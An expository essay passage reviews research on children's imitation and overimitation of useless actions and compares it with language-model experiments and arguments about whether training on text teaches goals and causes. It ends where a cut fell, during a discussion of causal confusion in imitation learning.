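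Younger children don't seem to reason this way about teachers. Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, tested 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months with a two-action sticker box. One demonstrator read a clipboard while operating the box and never saw the sticker. Another watched her own actions but ignored the child, and a third made eye contact, called the child by name and said "look!" Sometimes the first action was on a box that wasn't connected to the dispenser.

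The toddlers were less likely to copy an action on the separate box, but the type of demonstrator made no significant difference. When they got a sticker, they had done the first action beforehand only 12% of the time, compared with 67% for 3- to 5-year-olds on the same task. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, toddlers strongly expected a single action to be enough, which could have outweighed any hint from a teacher. A model in which they also recognised teaching fitted almost as well, so the result is only weak evidence that toddlers can't recognise teaching.

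Toddlers evidently know that a cause has to come before its effect. In a related study by Tecwyn, Mazumder and Buchsbaum (2023), the sticker came out after the first action but before the second. Toddlers then mostly tried the first action, even when it was on a separate box further from the dispenser. So when toddlers go straight to the second action, they probably aren't just repeating the last thing they saw.

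Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025), in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, gave a two-action task to 39 children aged 3 to 5 and 21 capuchin monkeys. What both species copied depended on whether an action was a plausible cause and on the demonstrator's communicative signals. Comparisons with several models suggested that only the children took the signals to mean that someone was teaching them.

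Eye contact does not always increase copying, though. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014), which studied 5- to 8-year-olds, the older children copied visibly useless actions more when the demonstrator made no eye contact. The objects were familiar boxes and blocks, so the children had little to learn about how they worked, and a teacher's signals may have been less useful.

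### Actions that work only some of the time

Many real actions are less dependable than they are in the model. A doorknob sometimes sticks, and a remote control sometimes needs a second press. A child who gave up on an action after one failure would miss many real causes.

Children take reliability into account when they copy actions. Hooppell (2007), in *Judicious imitation*, reports three studies that Schulz, Hooppell and Jenkins published in 2008. Toddlers and preschoolers copied an action more faithfully if it always worked than if it worked only sometimes, even when both had produced the effect the same number of times (for example, three times out of three and three times out of six). The third study suggests that preschoolers also consider whether an action reliably achieves the demonstrator's goal, not just whether the demonstrator achieved it. Less faithful copying can be a way of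 investigating the cause, because Hooppell points out that varying an unreliable action could help a child learn what the effect depends on.

Group membership can also outweigh reliability when children choose whom to copy. In *Group conquers efficacy*, children saw two demonstrators press different buttons. When both demonstrators belonged to the child's own group, 71% of 4-year-olds and 88% of 6-year-olds copied the one who always succeeded. When the more successful demonstrator belonged to another group, 75% of the 6-year-olds copied the less successful one from their own, while the 4-year-olds were about evenly split.

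Two-year-olds can pick the better of two unreliable causes, as Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik (2015) found in *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds*. An adult put one of two wooden blocks on a box, which always lit up and made a sound, and sometimes a marble also came out of a machine 30 centimetres away. The adult never said the blocks made anything happen, and the children had never touched them.

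In the first experiment, one block produced a marble four times out of six and the other twice out of six. When the children had a turn, 23 of 32 put the better block on the box. They could have chosen it by counting marbles, so in the second experiment both blocks produced four marbles, but one took six attempts and the other took 12. Of 32 new children, 22 chose the block with the better rate. The adult had used the worse block twice as often, so a child who copied the adult's most frequent action would have chosen that block.

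However, the worse block had also failed eight times and the better one only twice. Waismeyer and colleagues acknowledge that toddlers could have succeeded without estimating a rate, by avoiding the block with more failures. They regard the children's choice of action as better evidence of causal learning than a prediction would be. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer, but washing them would not prevent it. Still, the children performed an action they had just watched, so they may only have needed to associate one block with marbles. Doing B and C alone is a stronger test in this respect, because the children had to leave something out.

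### What the fit to the model leaves open

The model's predictions closely matched the children's choices. In the first experiment, the correlation between the predictions and the proportions of children making each choice was 0.93, but the researchers had chosen *π* and *b* to fit those same choices. The teaching experiment was a better test because they made no further adjustment, and the correlation there was 0.99, although this test involved only one new group and a handful of proportions.

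Many different mental processes could produce choices that fit the model this well. Each child gave only one response, so Buchsbaum and colleagues could not tell whether individual children weighed several possibilities or whether the mixture existed only across the group. Vul et al. (2014) describe a common pattern in which average judgements match the Bayesian answer while individual responses are scattered across the whole range of possibilities.

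Children as a group could match the probabilities from Bayes' rule even if each child considers only one explanation at a time and never calculates a probability. Suppose each child in the BC group thinks of an explanation, with the more natural ones coming to mind more often, and keeps it until a demonstration contradicts it. The child then tries others until one fits every demonstration so far. If explanations come to mind in proportion to their prior probabilities in the model, and only the two main ones are left after the demonstrations, about 55 children in 100 will end up believing that BC is enough and 45 that the toy needs a full sequence, which are the proportions Bayes' rule gives.

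An even simpler account also nearly fits the results. In this account, some children copy a whole successful sequence, while others copy the longest ending that all the successful sequences share. That ending is ABC for the ABC group, BC for the BC group and C for the C group. The two kinds of children would therefore behave the same way in the ABC group and differently in the other two. This roughly matches what happened, with 20 full copies in the ABC group, a split of 10 and 7 in the BC group, and 8 and 8 in the C group. Children who copied a shared ending would have to notice which sequences produced music, but they wouldn't need to think about what would happen if an action were missing.

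A different set of demonstrations could distinguish this account from the model. If ABC and DBC produced music and EBC did not, the successes would still share the ending BC, but the failure would show that BC is not enough. Children who copy the shared ending should do only B and C, while children who fit the model should copy ABC or DBC in full.

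## Why do children copy useless actions, and do language models do the same?

Preschoolers can use evidence to tell which actions make a toy play music, yet they also copy actions that plainly do nothing. This overimitation is hard to explain if children use what they know about causes to decide which actions to copy. The debate began with an experiment in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), which compared 3- and 4-year-olds with young chimpanzees.

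### The clear box and the opaque box

Horner and Whiten used two boxes, identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. A demonstrator tapped a bolt on top of the box with a stick, moved the bolt aside and poked the stick into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier. None of this helped get the reward out. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull the reward out of a tube. Only the clear box let a watcher see that the barrier kept the stick away from the tube, and so tell which actions mattered.

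The 12 chimpanzees, aged 2 to 6, lived at a sanctuary in Uganda. They all tried both boxes, and half started with the opaque one and half with the clear one. They copied both the useful and useless actions on the opaque box, but on the clear box they ignored the useless actions and went for its door. The children copied the useless actions on both boxes. Horner and Whiten suggested that children are more susceptible to cultural conventions, and may also attend to different parts of a demonstration.

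Tennie (2010) doubts that the chimpanzees imitated anything. Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so the demonstrator may have taught them only where to poke. Even so, they used the view through the clear plastic to decide which hole was worth poking, and the children did not, perhaps by choice.

Children may not understand a box even when it is clear. The tube was black and the reward was wrapped in black plastic, so children had to work out where the reward was. Marsh and colleagues cite evidence that children misjudge which actions matter even on very simple objects. The box may also encourage copying because the demonstrator uses one stick for everything. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, estimated that about 60% of overimitation studies had used this design. In their own task, children had to lift a small bucket out of a jar,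 and an adult circled the jar with a piece of string before bending a pipe cleaner into a hook. About a third of the children who saw this copied the circling. Overimitation therefore does not depend on using a single tool, though a third is well below the majorities often found in puzzle-box studies.

### Do children think the useless action works?

One explanation is that children misunderstand how the box works. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, proposed that when children see an adult deliberately act on an unfamiliar object, they automatically assume that the action is one of the causes of the result. On this view, children copy tapping the bolt for the same reason they copy opening the door.

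Lyons and his colleagues first trained 3- to 5-year-olds to spot useless actions, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007) explains that the training was meant to teach the children to ignore them. When the children later watched adults use needless steps to get a toy turtle out of a box, they copied those steps anyway. Lyons and colleagues report that children often did so even under time pressure and after direct warnings.

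Children who keep copying an action after a warning may believe it works, or they may be unsure. If an adult says to leave out anything unnecessary, and the child can't tell whether moving the bolt is necessary, the safe choice is to move it. Some psychologists think this fully explains overimitation. In their view, children assume that a deliberate action has some purpose, copy everything, and drop the useless parts later.

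Children's explanations of the actions fit this second explanation better. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson argued in 2011 that norm learning explains overimitation better than distorted causal learning does. Marsh and colleagues describe a study in which 5-year-olds said, before acting, whether they would do an unnecessary action and why. Of the children who went on to do it, only 10% had given a causal reason, and the other 90% couldn't explain it. The analysis left out the children who didn't do the action, so we can't tell whether their beliefs differed. The children who couldn't give a reason may also still have thought there was one.

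Marsh and colleagues showed 5- to 8-year-olds someone unclipping a box, needlessly tapping the lid twice and taking out a toy duck. The children then had to get the duck out as quickly as they could. Across five such tasks, they still copied a substantial number of useless actions. Afterwards they rated each action on a scale from sensible, marked by a smartly dressed man, to silly, marked by a clown. They were more likely to have copied the useless actions they rated as silly.

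This is hard to explain by a mistaken belief that the taps were needed. Children who skipped the taps had just learned that the lid opens without them, so they had the most reason to call the taps pointless. With a clown involved, though, some children may have copied the taps because they were funny.

Older children know more about boxes but overimitate more, which also seems to count against the mistaken-belief explanation. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* describes a Concordia University study that found little overimitation in toddlers between 16 and 21 months old. However, Speidel (2021) points out that useless actions also make a demonstration longer and harder to remember. Younger children may leave these actions out because they have forgotten them.

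### The proper way to do it

People can know that an action has no effect and still think it is proper, as with clinking glasses before drinking. If children see the useless steps in a demonstration this way, they should object when someone else leaves one out. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the usual test, in which a child watches an adult, takes a turn, and then watches a puppet take one. When the puppet does only the useful action, children often tell it that it made a mistake.

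By the time the child complains, the puppet has shown that the useless action is unnecessary, so a belief that the box needs it does not explain the complaint very well. Earlier experiments by the same three psychologists, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), also supported norms over causal confusion as the explanation. But a child who complains has usually just done the useless action. The complaint shows that the child now treats the action as a rule, but it doesn't prove that the child first copied it for that reason.

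Another social explanation is affiliation, the wish to be like someone or to get on with them. Marsh and colleagues review findings that support it. Children copy more from a sociable adult than from an aloof one, and more after watching someone being left out of a group. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children who have seen a quicker method also keep using the slow one if the person who showed it to them stays in the room.

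Affiliation is a weaker explanation when people copy strangers. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. While a real visitor watched, a researcher posing as a visitor used both useful and useless actions to get a reward out of it. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched then copied every useless action. They didn't know they were in an experiment, and nobody had offered to teach them anything. They might still have thought that visitors were supposed to use the exhibit this way, or have played it safe with an unfamiliar machine.

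Children don't assume that everything most people do is a rule, either. Evans (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action in front of 4- to 6-year-olds. The children tended to follow the majority, but not when most of the demonstrators performed the useless action.

### Copying first and thinking later

Each explanation has evidence for it, so some psychologists combine them. In the dual-process account, children first copy quickly and without much thought, especially when an action resembles one that usually has an effect, like pressing a button. If something makes them stop and consider the action, they may keep or drop it for social reasons, depending on whom they want to resemble and what they think the rules are.

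Schleihauf and Hoehl, in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested this by giving 5-year-olds a reason to dislike a demonstrator. While everyone was colouring, one adult tore up another's drawing, and a third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture. Then one of two adults, either the one who tore up the drawing or the one who comforted the victim, showed the child how to get a marble out of a clear box with a magnetic rod, adding four useless actions. The child was told that any method was fine and took a turn alone. The other of the two adults then showed the quick way, using only the rod, and the child had a second turn.

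The counts below combine the two groups that saw demonstrations.

| Useless action | Children who saw no demonstration (28) | First turn, after the slow method (61) | Second turn, after the quick method (61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a lever on the box | 14 (50%) | 35 (57%) | 21 (34%) |
| Press a button on the box | 3 (11%) | 45 (74%) | 29 (48%) |
| Tap the rod against the palm | 0 | 23 (38%) | 9 (15%) |
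| Clap | 0 | 10 (16%) | 7 (11%) |

On the first turn, the children copied the adult who tore up the drawing about as much as the one who helped. They copied an average of 1.6 and 2.1 useless actions out of four, respectively, which is not a reliable difference. This fits with the idea that children copy first and think later, and counts against the idea that they copy simply because they want to be like the demonstrator. On the second turn, copying fell in both groups.

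The account also implies that children should have dropped the useless actions sooner if the unpleasant adult had shown them, but the study did not find this. Schleihauf and Hoehl point out that on the second turn, only the children who had learned the slow method from the helper still did more useless actions than children who had seen no demonstration. But the two groups' averages were 1.2 and 1.0, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ.

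The children also did the useless actions that touched the box much more often than clapping or tapping the palm. Earlier studies found the same difference, and it has been one of the better arguments that children copy useless actions out of mistaken causal belief. Causes usually work by contact, and it isn't obvious why a social motive would make children favor actions that involve contact. In this experiment, though, half of the children who had seen no demonstration pushed the lever. On the first turn, the rates were 66% for contact actions and 27% for no-contact actions. Subtracting the rates among children who saw no demonstration leaves 35 and 27 percentage points, so most of the gap disappears.

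Whether children can see how the box works also matters. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, 6- and 7-year-olds copied more when the box's workings were hidden and when they had learned that the demonstrator had been taught how to use it. The 4- and 5-year-olds did not respond this way.

### When copying has a cost

In most of these experiments, an extra tap takes only a second or two, so children have little reason not to copy it. In *Rational over-imitation* (2016), Keupp, Bancken and colleagues found that preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when doing so had a material cost.

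A simple formula shows which explanations this result affects. Suppose a child copies an action when

$$pR + S > C$$

where *p* is the probability, in the child's view, that the reward depends on the action, *R* is the value of the reward, *S* is the value of following a norm or pleasing the demonstrator, and *C* is the cost of the action. When *C* is zero, any doubt about the box or any social motive is enough to make copying worthwhile.

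Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is worth 10 to a child, who now loses 4 by performing the useless action. A child who is certain the action is necessary will still copy it, because 10 is more than 4. A child who knows the action is useless, but thinks doing things properly is worth 3, will stop, because 3 is less than 4. A child with no social motive who thinks there is a one in five chance that the action matters will also stop, because 0.2 × 10 is only 2.

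The finding by Keupp and her colleagues therefore counts against a firm causal belief, at least among the children who stopped copying, and only if the reward was worth more to them than what they would lose by copying. It doesn't show whether children copy to follow a norm or because they vaguely suspect the action might do something. But it does show that preschoolers weigh copying against other things they want, which an imitator that copied every pattern it saw would not do.

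People do not always copy less when copying leaves them worse off. In one experiment in *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition*, adults overimitated even when they could earn money by being fast. The share who did so fell below half only when they believed that the demonstrator was another participant. In Zhao (2023), children could build a tower and collect marshmallows. When an adult had presented the tower as the goal, they copied the actions it required even at a significant material loss. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the actions that build the tower are not useless once the tower is the goal.

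### A community with an unexplained rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on language models that in some ways resembles the puzzle-box experiment. Three models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test. Two copies of GPT-5 nano belong to a community with a rule about how to write. The third model, Gemma-3 4B, is a newcomer that is not told the rule. In each round, the models can revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, but the newcomer receives the others' reasoning only if its message follows the rule. Otherwise, they reply "No response."

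The newcomer goes through 50 questions, at first only watching the other two and then taking part more and more. The rule is one of 48 that Wynn and colleagues chose because they were arbitrary, so that a model could not know them from its training. For example, every message might have to include a smiley face, have exactly three paragraphs, begin with the made-up word "gramblix", or use "velmish" in place of "a".

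The newcomer had a record of its last ten discussions but seldom followed the rule, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. The newcomer's accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues therefore tried four designs of what they call a normative module, in which a second model edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it.

| Module | How it edits the draft |
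|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes the draft consistent with the community's past messages |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down what the rule seems to be, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Compares the community's messages with newcomer messages that got no useful reply, then writes down and applies a rule |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member thinks the rule is, combines the estimates into one rule and applies it |

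Direct Edit did best on average, following the rule 61% of the time, although it never states a rule. The modules averaged 69% when Gemma 4 31B did the editing, but only about 35% with either Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano. More elaborate reasoning about other minds did not help much. In a smaller test with Qwen3 8B, the Theory of Mind module followed six rules 20.0% of the time. Estimating what the members thought of the newcomer raised this to 21.1%, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty.

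Some of the results look like surface copying. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the rule to begin with "zorbax" only about 2% of the time. An editor that understood that messages must start with a given word should do about equally well with either. Wynn and colleagues suggest that how models split words into tokens, the templates they have learned and the particular examples in each run may all contribute.

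### Copying the habits along with the rule

To test for overimitation, Wynn and colleagues gave individual community members habits that nobody enforced, drawn from the same list as the rules. For example, the rule might be to include a smiley, while one member also writes in lower case. They then measured the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied any of these habits, whether or not it also followed the rule.

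Wynn and colleagues found that combinations of module and model that followed the rule better also copied more of the habits. Many combinations copied habits more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take account of how the community responds to the newcomer, copied habits somewhat less. Wynn and colleagues conclude that models mimic behaviour well but cannot identify which behaviour a community requires, whereas children copy selectively.

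The result of comparing habits with rules depends partly on how they are counted. One of the paper's examples has one rule, to include a lightning bolt, and three habits: a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". If an editor copied each of the four independently half the time, it would follow the rule 50% of the time and copy at least one habit 87.5% of the time, even with no preference for the habits. A word like "side" can also appear in an answer by chance, much as children can push a lever without having seen anyone do it.

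In Direct Edit, the model was also following its instruction to make the draft consistent with "the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", which included the habits. Similarly, if a child is told "do it just like she did" and taps the lid, the tapping isn't evidence that the child misunderstands how the box works.

The newcomer also had little reason to be selective, because in this part of the experiment an unnecessary star had no penalty, while a missing lightning bolt ended the conversation. This is the *C* = 0 case in the formula, in which children also overimitate. The link between following the rule and copying habits could also reflect editing ability, because a model that has trouble inserting a symbol reliably will do badly at both.

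There was, however, enough information to tell the rule from the habits. One community member's habit can't be the rule if the other member gets replies without it. The Theory of Mind module made this harder to notice because it received the members' messages without labels showing who wrote them. But its instructions were to look for what appeared in every message and to prefer the simplest rule, so a message without a star should have been enough to exclude the star.

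### The 200-word limit

Wynn and colleagues tested whether models would copy more selectively if copying left little room for an answer. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. They also gave the community members much longer habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, or writing a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z.

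Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination. Gemma 4 31B had been the best at following rules, but with every module its accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues take this as a clear sign that the models kept copying indiscriminately.

But they infer the copying from the drop in scores and do not report how often the newcomer copied the long habits. Other things could have lowered the scores. Sonnets and long lists fill the transcripts with material irrelevant to the rule, which makes a small symbol harder to find, even for a model that has no tendency to copy the sonnets. Shortening a draft while keeping its reasoning, its answer and the required symbol is also a harder editing job. As in Speidel's objection about children, the manipulation changes the difficulty of the task along with the thing it is supposed to test.

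The two falls are not independent evidence, because a newcomer that misses the rule gets "No response." and loses access to the others' reasoning, and then answers more questions wrongly. Wynn and colleagues also note that the fall was largest for the combinations that had copied the most habits, and read this as a sign that they kept copying. But those combinations had also followed the rule best, so they had the most room to fall. It is also unclear how much the limit changed, since the standard instructions to the newcomer, as printed in the appendix, already ask for fewer than 200 words.

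The newcomer has only 4 billion parameters, which probably lowered its accuracy. Its size is a weaker objection than it may seem, because the modules controlled the edits to its messages, and Gemma 4 31B is considerably larger. Still, none of the three models included in the modules' averages was among the strongest available in late 2026.

The contrast with children is less certain. No children did this task. The preschoolers in Keupp's study stopped copying actions with objects, whereas the models had to leave out features of a text. The adults who overimitated while trying to earn money by being fast would also look unselective by this standard.

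The rules the models wrote down are better evidence that they confused habits with the rule, because these do not depend on the word limit or on how well a model edits. When the rule was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module identified it correctly, but added that every response must also include the star, "side" and "velmish". In another case, the rule was to include a star, but the Contrastive module did not mention the star and concluded that every response must include "velmish", which was only a habit.

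## Can training on human text teach goals and causes?

The editing models in the community experiment often mistook a habit for the rule, but that result doesn't show whether a better model would. Some researchers think text is the wrong kind of evidence for learning about goals and causes, however large the model. Others think a model couldn't predict text well without learning about both. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a survey of 480 language-processing researchers, who split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

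### Transmission and truth

Yiu and colleagues argue that training on human text does not teach goals and causes, because the training is not designed to find out what is true. They distinguish perception and causal inference, which build a picture of the world and revise it when new evidence contradicts it, from processes that pass on what people already think or do, whether or not it is true. A child who copies a useless tap on a box is passing on the tap without checking whether it does anything. In their view, language models only pass things on in this way. They even object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", since the word implies that the model can tell true from false.

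In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare the models with markets, bureaucracies and libraries. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them understands the whole economy. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues expect such models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, where knowing a goal or a cause would help most.

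The weak step in this argument is inferring what training produces from what it optimizes for. The training formula has no term for grammar either, yet Yiu and colleagues accept that the models' syntax is accurate. They could reply that text contains grammar but not the world. The disagreement would then be about how much evidence of goals and causes people leave in what they write.

A philosophical reply starts by comparing language models to libraries. A photocopy means something only because the original writer meant something, and the comparison treats a model's output the same way. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend this comparison against the objection that models write new sentences. A crude program that swaps names could print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence would be new, false and meaningful,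 but its words and grammar would still come from people.

New names are harder to explain than words whose reference is inherited from human text. Suppose a model writes code that draws an odd shape and calls the shape a "florp". Nobody has used the word for that shape before, so its reference can't come from human text. The simplest explanation is that the model meant the shape. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, and for them such cases are evidence that models have both. Someone who rejects that theory need not accept this conclusion. Whether models imitate goals depends less on the conclusion, since a model can represent a user's goal without having a goal itself.

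### Watching and intervening

A more technical objection comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (a correlation of 0.79). *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and suggests that wealth explains both.

In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has a one in two chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, separately, a one in two chance of winning many prizes. Poor countries do neither. A quarter of all countries therefore win many prizes, but half of the chocolate-eating ones do, because those are all rich. If a government made everyone eat chocolate, the country's chances would not change. In Pearl's notation, where *do* means setting something from outside,

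$$P(\text{prizes} \mid \text{chocolate}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{prizes} \mid do(\text{chocolate})) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

In a second imaginary world, chocolate does help countries win prizes. A quarter of countries eat a lot of it and have a one in two chance of winning many prizes. The rest have a one in six chance. A table of countries would look the same in both worlds: an eighth with both, an eighth with only chocolate, an eighth with only prizes, and five eighths with neither. But in the second world, compulsory chocolate would raise a country's chance to one in two. A longer table would not distinguish the two worlds. More generally, the causal hierarchy theorem shows that purely observational data cannot determine what an intervention would do without some causal assumptions.

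Zečević and colleagues argue that a language model can learn causal facts without measuring anything, because text already states them. For example, an encyclopedia states how temperature changes with altitude, which someone has already measured, and a model can learn that sentence as it learns any other. They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because its training text contained the causal fact and repeating it was the best prediction. Such a model would be a "causal parrot", and it would get some causes wrong because text also contains mistakes.

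Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that proving their conjecture would require tracing the facts in the training data, which is hardly feasible. Their tests only partly fit the conjecture. Given statements such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", models had to say whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, below the 75% it would have scored by always answering yes. GPT-4 answered every question correctly, and they suggest it may have trained on their published questions, though they call this speculation.

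With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 also correctly answered every question about causal chains of invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong". Nobody had written about these things, so calling this parroting means counting the rule for chaining causes as something the model recites. A model that can apply such a rule to unfamiliar things is much harder to distinguish from someone who reasons about causes. The parroting conjecture is more convincing for questions that people have already answered in print, such as whether eating chocolate helps people win Nobel prizes.

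Text also records interventions. Gardeners write that they moved a plant out of the sun and its leaves recovered, and programmers report which change stopped a crash. A model that reads these reports is learning passively, but the data are not purely observational, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning causes from them. The reasons people acted still matter. If gardeners move only dying plants, the moved plants may die more often than the others even if moving helps. Reports of experiments in which a coin toss decided which plants to move don't have this problem.

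### Predicting a writer with a purpose

For goals, the main argument in favour of text is that writers have them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes a chain in which a person's beliefs and desires lead to an intention, and the intention leads to words. Only the words reach the training data, but the earlier steps affect which words come next. If *z* stands for the writer's beliefs and desires, the best prediction is

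$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z P(\text{next} \mid z, \text{text})\,P(z \mid \text{text})$$

The last factor is an inference about the writer from what the writer has done so far, as in inverse planning.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements on list A, a third believe those on list B, and a third believe everything on both. Each article is a series of ten statements by one unnamed author. Suppose the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and an article opens with five statements from list A. An author who believed both lists would open this way only once in 32 articles, so the probability that the author believes just list A is 32/33, or 0.97.

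A model that works this out will give a probability of about 0.985 to another statement from list A, and the choice of list will add only 0.015 to its loss. A model that ignores the author will give the statement a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 to its loss. Training therefore pushes the model towards inferring the author, although nobody tells it that there are different authors. When Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for list A articles made it write like a list A author 89% of the time.

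In this toy world, though, a belief is just a list of sentences, so representing the belief is the same as representing the surface pattern. Goals are different, because people pursuing a goal write different things when their circumstances change. For example, a traveller whose train is cancelled starts asking about buses. Human text is full of such changes, so representing a writer's goal, such as where the traveller is going, may help a model predict what they write next.

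The same training rewards any shortcut that predicts equally well. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of understanding arguments. When researchers removed telltale cues, such as the word "not", BERT did little better than guessing. Andreas' argument is therefore stronger for goals that people pursue in many different ways than for goals that nearly always come with the same words. Andreas does not claim that this kind of inference is reliable, and compares it to teaching a computer grammar without labelled examples, which often produces the wrong grammar.

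Andreas discusses a result that bears on the claim that models have no conception of truth. Researchers asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, larger models did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect of systems that transmit popular beliefs. But when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%.

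Neither prompt contained the answers, so the model must have had some information that distinguished true answers from popular ones, even if it usually gave the popular ones. This might be knowledge of what careful people tend to write. Such knowledge is not the same as checking a claim against the world, but a library catalogue doesn't contain it.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

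Reading might also teach a model how to discover causes for itself. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, compare this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook. Suppose an expert always starts on an unfamiliar system by changing each part in turn to see what happens, then uses the results to reach a goal. A learner that copies the first stage in a new system will collect the information it needs, whatever that system's causes are. It must then use that information as the expert would.

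They tested this with a small network trained by behaviour cloning. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert that the network learned to imitate explored for five steps and then tried to make one variable as high as possible. In the training records, changing D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E.

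The network still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In another version, the network saw ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered. It learned to experiment on only those five, even with combinations that had not appeared in training.

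This contradicts the strong claim that imitation can yield causal knowledge only about systems somebody has already described. Willig and others, whom Lampinen and colleagues quote, had earlier written of language models that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess". But the network had an unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations in a single format, very unlike the web. It also had to intervene during the test, because observing was not enough.

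A further experiment, closer to the case of ordinary text, used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training. Given a few examples with explanations and reasoning in its prompt, Chinchilla could extend a strategy of experimenting to new cases. This shows that pretraining can prepare a model to pick up such a strategy, but because the examples supplied it, the result doesn't show whether Chinchilla would have experimented without them.

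### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that copes well with change must have learned a causal model.

Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and gets one point for being right and none for being wrong. An experimenter who can control the weather stops the rain on a proportion *q* of mornings, chosen at random, and tells the agent the proportion but not the mornings. If it would naturally rain with probability *p*, it now rains with probability (1 − *q*)*p*. The agent should stop carrying the umbrella when this falls to one half. If it switches at *q*\*, then

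$$p = \frac{1}{2(1-q^*)}$$

An agent that switches at 0.375 behaves as if the natural chance of rain were 0.8. The experimenter can then clear the clouds and see whether the switching point moves. If it does, the agent is acting as if clouds affect rain. If the agent always makes the best choice, its switching points must match the real weather, and so must the causal model the experimenter reconstructs from them.

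The general theorem applies to almost all decision tasks that meet its conditions, with exceptions for finely tuned cases.

| Condition | In the umbrella example |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others | It adapts to any mixture of forced rain, forced sun and cleared clouds |
| The variables include every common cause | Nothing outside the list affects both clouds and rain |
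| The experimenter knows what the agent gets points for | One point for being right |
| The agent's decision does not affect the environment | Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather |
| The best decision depends on the environment | Some climates call for an umbrella and others don't |

The agent need not be perfect, but if it falls slightly short of the best possible score, errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can choose well under such changes.

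None of this establishes that a particular language model has a causal model. Someone would first have to show that it adapts to this enormous range of changes, and high scores on a few sets of new problems are far from enough. The theorem's conditions also exclude most conversations and programming jobs, because the agent's actions in them affect what it faces later. The theorem covers changes in the environment but not in the goal. And an agent "must have learned" a causal model in the sense that an outsider could recover one from its choices, which leaves open what form the knowledge takes inside the agent.

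The theorem implies that, for tasks that meet its conditions, an imitator without an approximately correct causal model will do badly under some change, however many surface patterns it has learned. Finding that change may take a great many tests.

### The brake light

Imitation can also teach the wrong cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A camera inside the car records the road and the dashboard, and a system learns to drive from the recordings by behaviour cloning.

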